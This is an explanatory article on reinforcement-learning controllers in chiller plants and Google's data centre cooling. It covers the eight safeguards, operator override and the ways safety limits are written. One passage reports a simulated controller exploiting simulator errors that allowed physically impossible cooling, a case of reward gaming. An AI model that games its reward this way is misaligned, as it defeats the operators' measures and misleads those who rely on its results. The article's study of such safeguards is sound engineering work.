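# Safety limits, local checks and human supervision in industrial systems controlled by reinforcement learning

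## How an industrial plant is controlled and where reinforcement learning enters

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns, from recorded or live experience, which actions earn the most reward over time. Engineers have used it to build controllers that now partly run some cooling, chemical and gas plants. A learned controller reads the plant's sensors, proposes an action every few minutes or so, and usually leaves the existing equipment to carry it out. People set limits in advance, the plant's control system checks each proposal, and operators can take back control. Most of these arrangements are older than RL, and plants would have them without it, so this section first describes how an ordinary plant is controlled.

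### A chiller plant and its rules

Many large buildings are cooled by a chiller plant, a set of machines that chills water and pumps it round the building. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes two plants where Google, DeepMind (its sister company) and Trane (a supplier of building controls) tried a learned controller. One cools several buildings on a university campus, and the other cools a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

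The water in such a plant runs in two separate loops. In the first, chilled water picks up heat from the indoor air and returns to the chiller, a large refrigerating machine that moves the heat into the condenser water in the second loop. Pumps carry the condenser water to cooling towers outside, where evaporation releases the heat into the air. Big plants have several chillers, towers and pumps, partly for capacity and partly so that the building stays cool if one fails.

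The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), published by the American standards institute NIST, contains the standard vocabulary for industrial control. A sensor measures a physical property, such as the temperature of the water leaving a chiller. An actuator, such as a valve, motor or switch, changes the process. A controller compares the measurement with a target value, called the setpoint, and calculates a command for the actuator. Because the command alters the next measurement, the system forms a feedback loop.

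The most common kind of control loop uses proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control. It continually computes a correction from the current gap between the measurement and the setpoint, the sum of that gap over past time, and how fast the gap is changing.

A PID loop can hold water at 42°F or at 50°F, but it cannot determine which target is better. In one of the two plants that Luo and colleagues describe, each chiller's setpoint could be anywhere between 40 and 52°F (about 4 to 11°C), and the choice affects the electricity bill in opposing ways. *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?* (Zhao, Gammulle and Fernando, 2026) examines this trade-off in a simulated office building. Each extra degree Celsius in the chilled water made the chiller roughly 3% more efficient, but warmer water also meant pumping more of it, and pump power rises with about the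 cube of the flow. The best setpoint fell from about 7.75°C at light load to about 5.6°C at heavy load. The condenser loop also has a trade-off, because colder condenser water takes more fan power at the towers but reduces compressor power at the chillers.

Somebody also has to decide which machines run. At a load of around 200 tons of cooling (a ton is about 3.5 kilowatts), Luo and colleagues found that two chillers drew more power than one; at 800 tons two chillers drew less. Most plants settle such questions with a fixed set of programmed rules, the sequence of operations. ASHRAE (2021), the American society of heating and cooling engineers, published a model sequence for chilled-water plants, and for one common layout its main rules for adding a chiller run as follows:

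- Start another chiller if the running ones have been above a calculated fraction of their capacity for 15 minutes and the load is not falling quickly.
- Start another chiller if the supply water has been more than 2°F above its setpoint for 15 minutes.
- In ordinary running, keep each combination of machines for at least 15 minutes before changing it again.

To start the extra chiller, the control system in the model sequence first cuts the running chillers to 75% of their current load (a step that many modern machines can do without). It then starts or speeds up a condenser pump, waits, slowly opens the new chiller's water valve, and starts the machine only when the valve is fully open. The valve opens slowly because, according to the commentary, a bypass valve that opens quickly makes the load on a running chiller drop suddenly, and the chiller may trip (shut itself down). Rules like these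 incorporate a good deal of experience of what goes wrong in chiller plants. Together with the feedback loops, they make up the conventional controller, which ran the plant before any learned controller was installed and takes over again when someone switches the learned one off.

### The levels of control

Engineers arrange these functions in levels. At the bottom are the equipment loops, each holding one temperature, pressure or flow at its setpoint.

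The local control system sits above them. It is the on-site hardware and software that runs the sequence of operations, sends setpoints to the loops and drives the equipment. In a building, it is called the building management system. A refinery or chemical works has a distributed control system, in which a central supervisory controller sends setpoints to field controllers around the site. Smaller installations may use a programmable logic controller, an industrial computer that reads sensors and drives actuators directly.

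The next level up is supervisory optimisation, which revises the setpoints at intervals of minutes to hours to save energy or raise output. This level is optional in most plants. It often runs on a separate computer that is less robust than the local control system. If that computer stops, the plant keeps running on its existing setpoints and rules but loses some efficiency.

Operators watch the process from a control room, on screens that also let them change setpoints and other parameters. NIST describes human oversight as essential in most safety-critical operations. Hazardous plants also have shutdown systems with their own sensors, logic and valves. Engineers commonly keep these systems independent so that a fault in the ordinary controls does not disable them.

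Learned controllers are mostly added at the supervisory level. The controller that Luo and colleagues tested sent the building management system recommended setpoints and choices about which machines to run. Trane's system had a switch between its own rules and these recommendations, and could alter an unsafe action before passing it on. *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025) describes a similar design for an Australian university, which sets the chilled-water flow through each of four chillers.

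Research on chemical and similar processes uses RL both at the level that schedules setpoints and in the PID loops below it, according to *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025). Many of the lower-level projects keep the PID controller and use RL to tune it, or build the PID formula into the learned controller. In others, the learned controller sets a coolant flow or valve position directly. The difference matters for safety because an error in a valve position reaches the process at once, whereas a PID loop given a bad setpoint still behaves normally and moves towards the wrong target at its usual pace.

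### States, actions, rewards and policies

In RL, the state is what the controller knows about the chiller plant at a given moment. Luo and colleagues used 50 measurements, including temperatures, flow rates and which machines were on, updated every five minutes. The engineers picked these from the 176 available because they seemed relevant. The action is what the controller can change. In this plant it covered 12 quantities, including the temperature setpoint of each of three chillers, the flow of condenser water, and the number of chillers, towers and pumps in use.

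The reward is a number that scores each step. In this plant it was minus the energy that the plant used during the five minutes, so that less energy meant a higher score. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state, and learning means searching for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total reward:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t\right], \qquad r_t = -(\text{energy used in step } t)$$

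The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1, and values below 1 give later rewards less weight. Rewards are summed over time because actions have delayed effects. For instance, Luo and colleagues' plant had a rule against switching chillers on and off more than once in two hours, so a chiller shut down at four o'clock is unavailable for a load arriving at five. To handle such delays, many RL methods learn an action-value function, which predicts the total reward that will follow a given action in a given state.

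The savings figures make the gain from reinforcement learning (RL) over good rules look more settled than it is. Luo and colleagues measured savings of about 9% and 13% at their two sites, in three-month trials that mostly alternated daily between RL and Trane's rules. In simulation, Zhao and colleagues compared RL with the best achievable result as well as with rules. In two plants without storage, the learned controller matched an exhaustive search but beat the best simple rule by only 1.3% and 0.18%.

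Part of the gap probably comes from the rules chosen for comparison. Trane's rules held the condenser water at a fixed setpoint. Zhao and colleagues' controller also did better against a fixed condenser setpoint, saving 2.9%, though this is still far below 9%. The real plants had more machines and setpoints to coordinate, and Luo and colleagues report that the rules had been tuned before the trial. The simulated plants were deliberately small, and each test covered a single summer week.

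Adding a large tank of chilled water, which could be filled when electricity was cheap, changed the results. The learned controller cut the weekly cost by 7.8%, compared with 6.3% for the best rule and 17.4% for a schedule made with perfect knowledge of the future. A second controller, trained with the same algorithm but a different random seed, cut the cost by only 4.0%.

### Model-predictive control

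Model-predictive control (MPC) is an established alternative to RL at the supervisory level. It uses an explicit mathematical model of the process, often derived from physics. At each step, the controller takes the current state, uses the model to predict the effects of various action sequences over the next few minutes or hours, and solves for the best sequence. It applies only the first action, then takes new measurements and solves the problem again. RL usually does the heavy computation in advance, during training, which produces a policy that the controller only has to evaluate in operation.

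*Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann et al., 2025) describes model predictive control (MPC) and reinforcement learning (RL) as having almost opposite strengths. In MPC, a requirement that the supply water stay below 45°F becomes one more condition in the optimisation problem, and the solver discards any plan that breaks it, although this guarantee depends on the model's accuracy. Limits are hard to enforce in RL, and a policy may behave unpredictably in conditions outside its training data. However, MPC needs a model simple enough to optimise over, and with nonlinear models the solver may not find an answer in the time available, whereas a trained neural network computes its answer in a short and predictable time.

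Luo and colleagues chose RL because MPC would have required them to create, validate and maintain a detailed physical model of each building. That effort can be hard to justify for an older building. Their argument is fair but limited because, as Reiter and colleagues point out, many successful RL applications also depend on a model, namely the simulator used to train the policy. In the comparisons Reiter and colleagues collected, MPC mostly performed better when a good model existed, by less than 4% in two studies and by 16% in a third. RL performed better in some cases where the model was poor.

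The boundary between reinforcement learning and model predictive control (MPC) is also blurred in practice. The controller designed for the Australian campus plans over a 24-hour forecast and carries out only the first step, as MPC does, but it uses a learned policy instead of a solver.

### Why the limits have to come from outside

The reward in the chiller plant measures only energy use. Switching off every chiller uses almost no energy and so earns nearly the highest possible reward, while the building overheats. The formula omits comfort, minimum flow through a chiller, and wear on the compressors. An experienced operator considers these without being told, but the learned controller accounts for them only if engineers include them as a term in the reward or as a separate limit. The Australian design takes the first approach, with a reward that puts meeting the constraints first.

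Zhao and colleagues saw a small version of the problem during training. Whenever an error in their simulated plant allowed physically impossible cooling, the learned controller quickly found and exploited it. They caught these errors by reporting each controller's unmet cooling demand and highest supply temperature alongside its energy use, since low energy use alone would not have revealed them.

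A second difficulty is that the controller learns by trial and error. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, notes that RL researchers have traditionally had simulators where they can try anything and generate millions of runs at almost no cost. Neither is possible in a working plant. An untrained controller that experiments with valves and chillers can trip machines, wear them out or leave a building without cooling. Learning on a real plant is also slow. Zhao and colleagues' storage controller trained for 100,000 hourly decisions, which a laptop simulated in minutes but which would take more than eleven years on a real plant.

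An alternative is to learn from the plant's own records, but these cover only a narrow range of actions. Luo and colleagues started with somewhat less than a year of data from the conventional controller, whose fixed rules kept many of the setpoints at the same value throughout. Such data show what happens at that value and very little about any other. The team's first models often ignored the actions and predicted energy use from the state alone, for instance from the weather and the load. Their average prediction error was low because the actions hardly varied in the records, but they had not learned to compare one action with another, which the learned controller needed them to do. The learned controller's own operation produced far more varied data, but only about 300 samples a day, and the facility manager expected the controller to match the old rules within a few weeks.

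## Google's data centre cooling system: from recommendations to direct control

Google introduced machine learning into its data centre cooling in two stages. In 2016 a program recommended settings and the operators applied them. By August 2018 a learned controller was adjusting the cooling equipment directly in several data centres, while operators supervised it. The company published a list of eight safeguards for this second system, but very little about how often they were needed.

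A data centre is a building full of servers, which give off a lot of heat and can slow down or be damaged if they get too hot. Large data centres use much the same pumps, chillers and cooling towers as the commercial buildings described above. Google's data centres are easier to cool in one respect, because their demand for cooling is relatively stable, according to Luo and colleagues, whereas demand in a commercial building changes with the number of people inside.

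### The advisory system of 2016

Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, described the first system. They trained a group of neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors, such as temperatures, power, pump speeds and setpoints, to predict the building's power usage effectiveness (PUE). PUE is the ratio of the building's total energy use to the energy used by the computing equipment, so a PUE of 1.0 would mean that cooling and other overheads used no energy. Two more groups of networks predicted the temperature and pressure in the data centre over the next hour. The system used these predictions to simulate each recommended action and check whether it would take the plant outside its operating limits.

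The team tested the system on a live data centre and published a graph of a typical day, in which PUE dropped when they turned the recommendations on and rose when they turned them off. They reported a 40% cut in cooling energy, which they equated to a 15% cut in PUE overhead, the part of the ratio above 1.0. Cooling must therefore have made up a little under two-fifths of the overhead. In a building with a PUE of 1.10, a 15% cut in overhead would lower PUE to 1.085 and save about 1.4% of the total electricity.

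Switching the system on and off within a day is a reasonable test because the weather and the computing load have little time to change. However, the published result covers one site, and the post describes the saving both as "up to" 40% and as a consistent 40%.

### Why Google moved to direct control

The operators told the developers that the recommendations had taught them some new practices, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines, but took too much effort and supervision to carry out. Gamble and Gao (2018) trace the idea of direct control to this feedback in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*. The system they describe makes a decision every five minutes, or 288 a day, which would be a heavy burden for operators to carry out by hand alongside their other work.

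The advisory period also served as a long trial in which every action went through a person. According to the news article *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018), Joe Kava, then Google's vice president for data centres, said managers had come to trust the earlier system and had few concerns about delegating more to its successor.

### One five-minute cycle

The learned controller runs in the cloud, away from the data centre it controls. Each cycle has six steps:

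1. The controller collects a snapshot of the cooling system from thousands of sensors.
2. Its neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use and temperature.
3. It discards the actions that it has low confidence in or that would break its safety limits, and picks the remaining one with the lowest predicted energy use.
4. It sends that action to the data centre.
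5. The local control system compares the action with its own limits.
6. If the action passes, the local control system carries it out, and the results appear in later snapshots.

Gamble and Gao do not explain what happens to an action that fails at the fifth step. The local control system might ignore it, alter it to fit the limits, or take over from the learned controller. Trane's system could alter an unsafe action, but Google's own plants may work differently.

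### The eight safeguards

Gamble and Gao discuss three of the mechanisms at some length (uncertainty estimation, two-layer verification and human override) and give the others a line each, so some of the purposes in the last column are inferred from what the mechanism does.

| Safeguard | How it works | What it is meant to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation | The controller estimates its confidence in each possible action and drops those with low confidence. | Actions that look good only because the predictions are unreliable, for instance in conditions that the training data hardly cover |
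| Two-layer verification | The controller tests its chosen action against one list of limits, and the local control system tests it against another. | Mistakes in the cloud software, and commands that are unsuitable for the particular site |
| Constant communication | The cloud system and the plant stay in continual contact. | A lost connection, which would leave the plant acting on old instructions |
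| Continuous monitoring | The system watches for violations of the safety limits. | Actions that passed the checks but had worse effects than predicted |
| Automatic failover | If the controller violates a limit, the system switches to a "neutral state". | A controller that would otherwise go on making the same mistake |
| Smooth transfer | The system avoids abrupt changes during a failover. | Sudden jumps in temperature, flow or equipment use caused by the switch itself |
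| Backup rules | The plant keeps its conventional rules, ready to take over. | A plant left without automatic control after the learned controller is off |
| Human override | Operators can leave AI control at any time, and their commands supersede the controller's. | Problems that people notice but the automatic checks miss |

Uncertainty estimation and two-layer verification can stop a bad action before it reaches the equipment. Monitoring and failover respond only after the plant has crossed a limit. They shorten the violation, so their value depends on how quickly the system detects it and how much harm can occur in the meantime.

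According to *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI*, a manager could watch the controller at work, see its confidence level for the changes it planned, and intervene if something looked wrong. Managers could therefore respond to a doubtful action before any sensor reading crossed a limit.

Gamble and Gao do not define the term "neutral state". When operators choose to leave AI control, the plant returns to its conventional controller. An automatic failover might do the same, or it might first hold the equipment at a safe fixed setting.

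### Who writes the two lists of limits

The data centre operators define the first list, which the learned controller applies in the cloud before it sends anything. The second list is what Gamble and Gao call the local control system's "own set of constraints". They do not say who wrote it, but they add that the double check leaves operators in full control of the operating boundaries. Google's operating staff therefore probably have the final say over both lists, and the second probably reflects the equipment and conditions at each site.

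If that is right, the two layers protect well against some errors but little against others. If a bug in the cloud software makes it request water at 70°F when the operators' maximum is 60°F, the local control system can catch the error even though the first check failed. But if staff have wrongly entered 70°F as the maximum in both lists, the command passes both checks.

### The narrow operating range

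Google also restricted the controller to a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed. Gamble and Gao write that Google did this for safety and reliability, even though it meant smaller energy savings. They planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

In the simulated office plant described earlier, a controller limited to chilled-water setpoints between 6 and 7°C would miss the best setting under both heavy and light load, and so use more energy. But it would also stay closer to conditions that the operators know well and that appear in the plant's records.

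The savings lost by restricting a learned controller's operating range are hard to foresee, because the controller sometimes finds savings where operators were not looking. Dan Fuenffinger, one of Google's operators, said it was "amazing" to see the controller use winter weather to make colder water than usual, which reduced the energy needed for cooling inside the building. A minimum water temperature based on past practice could have prevented this. Google has not published the width of the range or an estimate of the savings it gave up, and has not said whether it later widened the range.

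### The 12 and 30 percent figures

For the direct controller, Gamble and Gao report energy per ton of cooling, in kilowatts per ton, which accounts for changes in how much heat the plant has to remove. Compared with a baseline from before AI control, the plant used 12% less energy per ton when the controller launched and around 30% less nine months later. Their graph runs from September 2017 to July 2018, so the controller had been running for most of a year when Google announced it.

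The earlier 40% figure for the advisory system and the later 30% figure for direct control measure different things, so they do not show that direct control performed worse. The 40% is a reduction in total cooling energy, found by switching recommendations on and off at one data centre. The 30% is an improvement in efficiency over past performance, achieved by a controller with deliberately tight limits. Gamble and Gao did not specify whether the period before AI control included the time when operators were following the program's advice. If it did, the 30% was in addition to whatever the advice had already saved.

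Gamble and Gao attribute the rise in savings from 12% to 30% to learning. Their explanation is plausible, as the number of training examples grew from roughly 12 million to more than 80 million over the same months, but the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the extra data. The graph shows a trailing twelve-month figure, but the controller had run for less than twelve months, so the mix of seasons in that figure changed over time. The launch figure came from early autumn, while the later ones included a winter, when, by Fuenffinger's account, the controller made some of its savings. The daily alternation in Luo and colleagues' trials dealt with this problem better.

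Jonathan Koomey, a specialist in data centre energy use, put cooling at around 10% of a data centre's electricity bill in 2018, so a 30% saving on cooling would cut the total bill by about 3%. He expected larger gains from optimising the computing itself.

### What Google has not published

Gamble and Gao describe the system as operating "safely and dependably", but Google has not published how often the plant crossed a safety limit, how often the automatic failover activated, or how often operators overrode the controller. Those counts would be the evidence for the claim, preferably alongside the same counts for the old rules, which Google has not published either.

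Counts of overrides and failovers would still need interpretation. Few overrides might mean that the controller behaved well or that the operators had stopped watching closely. Frequent failovers might mean that the controller was poor, or that the threshold was cautious, using some extra energy but preventing problems. The design of the safeguards is credible, but without any numbers outsiders cannot assess how well they perform.

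In 2016, Evans and Gao promised to explain their method in an upcoming publication. Electronics Cooling's *DCIM and DeepMind Take 2 AI to Control Google's Data Center Cooling* (2018) said that much of the data from Google's further studies was still unpublished.

Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) describes the 40% saving from Google's 2016 test as still the industry's best-known benchmark, but cautions that reported savings are not always comparable and may not predict what another operator can achieve. Data Centre Magazine (2026) attributes the 40% to Google's global fleet, along with a 15% improvement in PUE, although the test took place at a single data centre and the 15% referred only to PUE overhead, the part of the ratio above 1. An efficient building could not improve its whole PUE by 15%, since a ratio of 1.10 would fall to about 0.94, and PUE cannot go below 1.

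Google does not appear to have published details of how the controller runs today, including how many data centres use it and whether all eight safeguards remain. Google reports an average PUE of 1.09 across its fleet for 2025, but that figure depends on building design, equipment and many other factors, so it does not measure the learned controller's contribution.

### A separate Google system on the server floor

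Another Google team, Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues (2018), published a much fuller account of a different cooling controller in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*. Their controller regulated the temperature and airflow inside a server floor by setting the fan speeds and water valves of several dozen air handling units, which blow cooled air towards the servers. By their description, the DeepMind work had changed the temperature of the water leaving the cooling towers and the setpoints for chilled water.

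The controller started with almost no information about the building. It varied the fan and valve settings at random for three hours, staying within a safe range taken from past operation and limiting the size of each change to protect the hardware. It used the results to learn a simple linear model of how each unit affected nearby temperatures and pressures. It then used this model for model-predictive control, replanning every 30 seconds.

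The team also trained a model on a week of records from the existing PID controllers, 56 times as much data as the three hours of experiments had produced. The controller using that model held temperatures and pressures less accurately than the one based on the experiments and, in comparable conditions, cost about 7% more to run. The old controllers' records covered too narrow a range. Luo and colleagues later found the same problem in their own building data.

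Compared with the PID controllers, the new controller cut the cost of fan power and water by 6% when it used the same kind of temperature target, and by about 9% when it directly controlled the air temperature in front of the servers. The tests were short, lasting about a day for each version of the new controller and a week for the PID controllers. The PID controllers cost less to run when the load was light and the water was cool.

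Later literature has sometimes misreported these results. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) credits the system with a 17.9% cost reduction. That figure matches the fall from 142.2 to 116.7 in the score that the controller was optimising, but Lazic and colleagues warn that this score is not exactly the cost in dollars. The 2026 paper also cites them as criticising the 40% claim because it lacked peer review and reproducibility. Their paper does not make this criticism, and it cites DeepMind's work as a demonstration that machine learning can improve PUE.

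### Whether the 2018 controller counts as reinforcement learning

Gamble and Gao do not use the term "reinforcement learning" (RL) in their post, but *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* and ITPro's *Google hands over data centre cooling controls to AI* both call the technique reinforcement learning and link it to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Rawat's 2026 survey counts the trials in commercial buildings as a confirmed use of RL, but excludes Google's data centres unless a public primary source shows that the controller used RL rather than predictive control.

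There is some reason for the caution, because a program that predicts the energy use of many possible actions and picks the one that uses the least could be classed as either model-predictive control or reinforcement learning. Google's researchers have used the labels loosely. Lazic and colleagues call their system both model-predictive control and model-based reinforcement learning, and they list a 2014 paper by Jim Gao, on machine learning for data centres, among earlier examples of predictive control.

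The best evidence on the other side comes from Luo and colleagues, who write that their "core RL algorithm" is similar to the one that controlled cooling in Google's data centres, and cite the 2018 post. They added to the algorithm to handle several chillers, more limits and a less stable load. Their statement is a first-hand account from the companies that built the data centre system, and arguably meets Rawat's condition. Rawat himself describes their work as building on earlier reinforcement learning at Google.

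It therefore seems reasonable to treat the 2018 system as RL, although Google has never published its algorithm and "similar" could cover sizeable differences. The case is weaker for the 2016 system, whose networks learned from historical records to predict PUE, temperature and pressure. Evans and Gao's description does not show that the system learned a policy from the results of its own recommendations.

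## How safety limits are written down

A program can test a safety limit if it is written as an inequality, such as "supply water temperature ≤ 45°F", which is either true or false for any given temperature. It cannot test an instruction such as "keep the building comfortable". Luo and colleagues published several limits from their commercial buildings and described how hard they were to write. Google has not published either list of limits that its data centre controller applies.

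### Limits on commands and limits on readings

An action constraint limits what the controller may command. The range given earlier for a chiller's temperature setpoint $a$ is an example:

$$40 \le a \le 52 \quad (^\circ\text{F})$$

An observation constraint limits what the sensors will later read. One example caps the highest reading of a temperature sensor at 45°F over the period that the controller looks ahead. With a reading every five minutes and a 15-minute horizon, this becomes

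$$\max(o_1, o_2, o_3) \le 45 \quad (^\circ\text{F})$$

Software can guarantee the action constraint by checking each setpoint before sending it and discarding any outside the range. The water temperature 15 minutes later depends on the command, the weather, the number of people in the building and how the equipment responds, so the software can only test a prediction of it. Luo and colleagues claim only that their controller respects the observation constraints if its prediction model is correct.

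Electricity grids have the same division between limits on commands and limits on their effects. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes limits on commands as straightforward to enforce, since the designer can restrict the choice of actions. Keeping the resulting voltages and line flows within limits is much harder because the network responds in complicated, nonlinear ways.

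The guarantee covers only the command. For example, if a chiller's sensor reads 2°F too high, the chiller will deliver water at 43°F when the command is 45°F.

Some limits on commands also depend on the current state of the plant. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) tested whether language models could judge if commands to industrial machines were safe. One command set a machine's speed to 100 revolutions per minute, which is safe only when nothing is interrupting a protective light beam. Each command was paired with one machine state in which it was safe and one in which it was unsafe. Without the state, none of the four models could reliably tell the cases apart, even when given the rules. With the state, the best model got 13 of 15 pairs right. A simple program that applied the rules got all 15, as expected, because the same rules defined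 the correct answers.

Software can also check a command exactly against the two-hour rule for switching chillers, but only if it has an accurate record of recent switching.

Observation constraints also differ in how far ahead the controller must plan. In Luo and colleagues' plants, a change in water flow took effect within about five minutes, whereas the order in which the chillers were rotated affected whether their use stayed balanced, as required, over several weeks. The team left the rotation order out of the learned controller's actions because its timescale was so different from those of the other actions.

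### Limits on average cost

The standard mathematical framework for RL with limits is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). An ordinary Markov decision process consists of the states, actions and rewards described earlier, plus the probabilities of moving from one state to another. The constrained version adds a second score, the cost, and a budget $d$ for it:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} c_t\right] \le d$$

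In a chiller plant, the cost $c_t$ might be the number of degrees the water is above 45°F. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ stands for the average over many runs of the policy $\pi$.

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) explain in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that this form is popular partly because the cost has the same structure as the reward, so existing RL algorithms need little modification. One common method subtracts the cost, multiplied by a weight, from the reward. It raises the weight while the average cost is above the limit and lowers it when the average cost is below the limit.

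A controller can meet a limit on average cost and still perform very badly on some days. Suppose the budget is 12 per day, the cost is the sum of the degrees above 45°F at each five-minute reading, and $\gamma$ is 1. Controller A lets the water run 1°F too warm for an hour every day, which is 12 readings at a cost of 1 each. Controller B stays below 45°F on 29 days out of 30, but supplies water at 60°F for two hours on the other day. The cost that day is 24 × 15 = 360, so the 30-day average is also 12. Both controllers meet the limit, but few people would notice A's lapses, while B's lapse would leave the building with very little cooling.

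Engineers can give large violations more weight, for instance by squaring the excess. B's bad day then counts as 5,400, or 180 a day on average, which is far above the allowed average. But the same failure once every 450 days would average exactly 12 and pass.

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a simpler example. At each step, a controller can go left, which earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, or go right, which stops both. If average damage is limited to 5 units, the best policy under that limit goes left with probability 5/6 at each step. About one run in six does no damage, but more than one in eight does over 10 units. A policy that goes left exactly five times earns the same average reward and never exceeds 5 units of damage.

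### Per-step limits, probability limits and penalties

Designers have other ways to write a limit, and the two imaginary controllers fare differently under each.

| Form | Example | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average limit | Degrees above 45°F, added over all readings, average at most 12 a day | Meets it | Meets it |
| Probability limit | At most a 5% chance per day of any reading above 45°F | Breaks it (100%) | Meets it (about 3%) |
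| Per-step limit | No reading ever above 47°F | Meets it | Breaks it |
| Penalty in the reward | Subtract $w$ for each degree above 45°F at each reading | Loses $12w$ a day | Loses $12w$ a day on average |

The worse controller passes the probability limit in the table because that limit restricts how often the temperature crosses the threshold, but not by how much. A threshold of 47°F and a probability of 1% would reverse the result. The penalty is the same for both controllers, so the one that uses less energy ranks higher.

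Limits on averages can still be useful if they are strict enough. Wachi and colleagues point out that the probability of at least one violation is never greater than the expected number of violations. If a controller averages at most 0.01 violations a day, then at most one day in a hundred can contain any. Probability limits are hard to solve for directly, so researchers use this fact to replace them with stricter limits on averages.

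The suitable form depends on the hazard. An average limit may work well for a building that can be slightly warm for an hour, or for some power lines that can carry a brief overload. A vessel that ruptures above a certain pressure needs a per-step limit, because lowering the pressure afterwards does not undo the rupture. According to Bloor and colleagues, chemical and similar processes typically need limits that hold at every step, both during and after learning. Standard CMDP methods mainly offer average safety once learning is complete.

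### Why penalties are hard to set

Luo and colleagues could tolerate small violations of their observation constraints, so they could have used penalties, but they found it "very hard to elicit specific penalty values". They gave little explanation. The likely difficulty is that the reward measures energy, so a manager would have to say how many kilowatt-hours would justify water that is one degree too warm for five minutes, and then answer similar questions for every other observation constraint. The figure of 45°F, by contrast, describes the plant in terms the manager already uses.

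Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give more general reasons from deep learning. A penalty weight has no meaning on its own because it depends on the units of the other terms in the formula. The effect of changing it is hard to predict, and a value that works for one task may fail on another. If there are several weights, they have to be tuned together.

In *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026) ran model-predictive control in simulated commercial buildings, with the comfortable temperature range written first as a strict limit on the predicted temperature and then as a penalty for leaving it. In theory, the two versions give the same answer once the penalty weight exceeds the limit's shadow price, which is the extra cost of tightening the limit slightly. In the 30 training scenarios,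 a weight of 10,000 was high enough. With a weight of 3,000, there was about six times as much discomfort, for a 3% saving on energy and carbon.

The weight of 10,000 did 3.9% worse than the strict limit across 48 new buildings, and 11.6% worse in Phoenix, because the shadow price varies with the building and climate. A weight chosen at one site may therefore be too low at another.

Learned controllers had more trouble. With a fixed penalty, the learned controller never reliably kept rooms within the comfortable range, even though the penalty's weight was high enough in theory. When the weight could rise during training, discomfort fell to less than a tenth of the fixed-penalty level by the end. A third version replaced each action with the nearest one predicted to keep the room comfortable, and had the least discomfort from the start. However, its energy use rose late in training, and the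 researchers did not find out why. Only two runs of each version lasted that long.

Penalties suit preferences better than safety requirements, but they have an advantage when no action can meet the limit, for instance when a cold building is warming up in the morning. A strict limit then leaves the controller with no valid action, while with a penalty it can still rank the bad options. Chen and colleagues had to add a rule to their strict version for this case, telling the controller to make the violation as small as possible first and then reduce the cost. Penalties also did better when the researchers valued comfort at less than it cost to provide.

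### Writing 83 limits for one controller

Luo and colleagues worked with Trane and the facility managers to define 59 action constraints and 24 observation constraints. The managers could easily judge whether a particular situation was acceptable, but they had never had to list every unacceptable situation in advance, in a form that a program could test. Some sensors also used different units from the limits that applied to them.

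The first list of limits included combinations that left no permitted action. The developers discovered this when the controller produced no output in some of its five-minute cycles, and the plant returned to its conventional controller.

To see how such a conflict can arise, suppose that the load requires a second chiller, that each running chiller needs at least 1,000 gallons of condenser water a minute, and that the total flow may change by at most 200 gallons a minute in one step. If the flow is now 1,500, the controller can raise it only to 1,700, but two chillers need 2,000. Each rule is sensible, and from a flow of 1,800 the controller could meet all of them, so someone reading through the list could easily miss the conflict.

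Other limits were too tight. The developers regularly compared the learned controller's choices with the conventional controller's, and several times found that the conventional controller had taken an action that the new limits prohibited. In some cases both controllers broke the same observation constraint. In one trial, the learned controller met its observation constraints most of the time, about as often as the conventional controller did.

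The comparison with the old controller is useful because counting only the learned controller's violations could have made it look dangerous when the limit was wrong. But the old controller's behaviour does not prove that a limit is wrong. It may have been wearing out equipment for years without anyone noticing, so someone still has to decide what each limit protects.

### A limit that moves

Some of the limits were formulas. Luo and colleagues give one that nests several calculations, in which $t_1$ is a temperature reading and the other symbols are a mixture of measurements and values chosen by the facility manager. Split into three steps, with $k$ and $g$ added for the intermediate results, it becomes:

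$$k = \frac{h_1 - l_1}{h_2 - l_2}$$

$$g = \max\left(h_1,\; \min\left(l_1,\; l_1 + k\,(o_1 - l_2)\right)\right)$$

$$t_1 \le \min\left(h_3,\; g + 3\right)$$

They do not identify each symbol, but the structure resembles a common building rule that allows warmer supply water in mild weather. On that reading, $o_1$ is the outdoor temperature. Take the invented values $h_1=42$, $l_1=48$, $l_2=50$, $h_2=80$ and $h_3=50$, all in °F, and work through the steps:

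1. The slope $k$ is (42 − 48)/(80 − 50) = −0.2, so the target water temperature $g$ falls by 0.2°F for each degree that the outdoor temperature rises above 50°F.
2. At 65°F outdoors, the target is 48 − 0.2 × 15 = 45°F. At 80°F, it is 48 − 0.2 × 30 = 42°F.
3. The "min" and "max" in the second step keep the target between 42 and 48°F, which changes nothing in these two cases.
4. Adding the tolerance of 3°F gives limits of 48°F and 45°F.
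5. The "min" in the last step prevents the limit from exceeding 50°F, which again changes nothing here.

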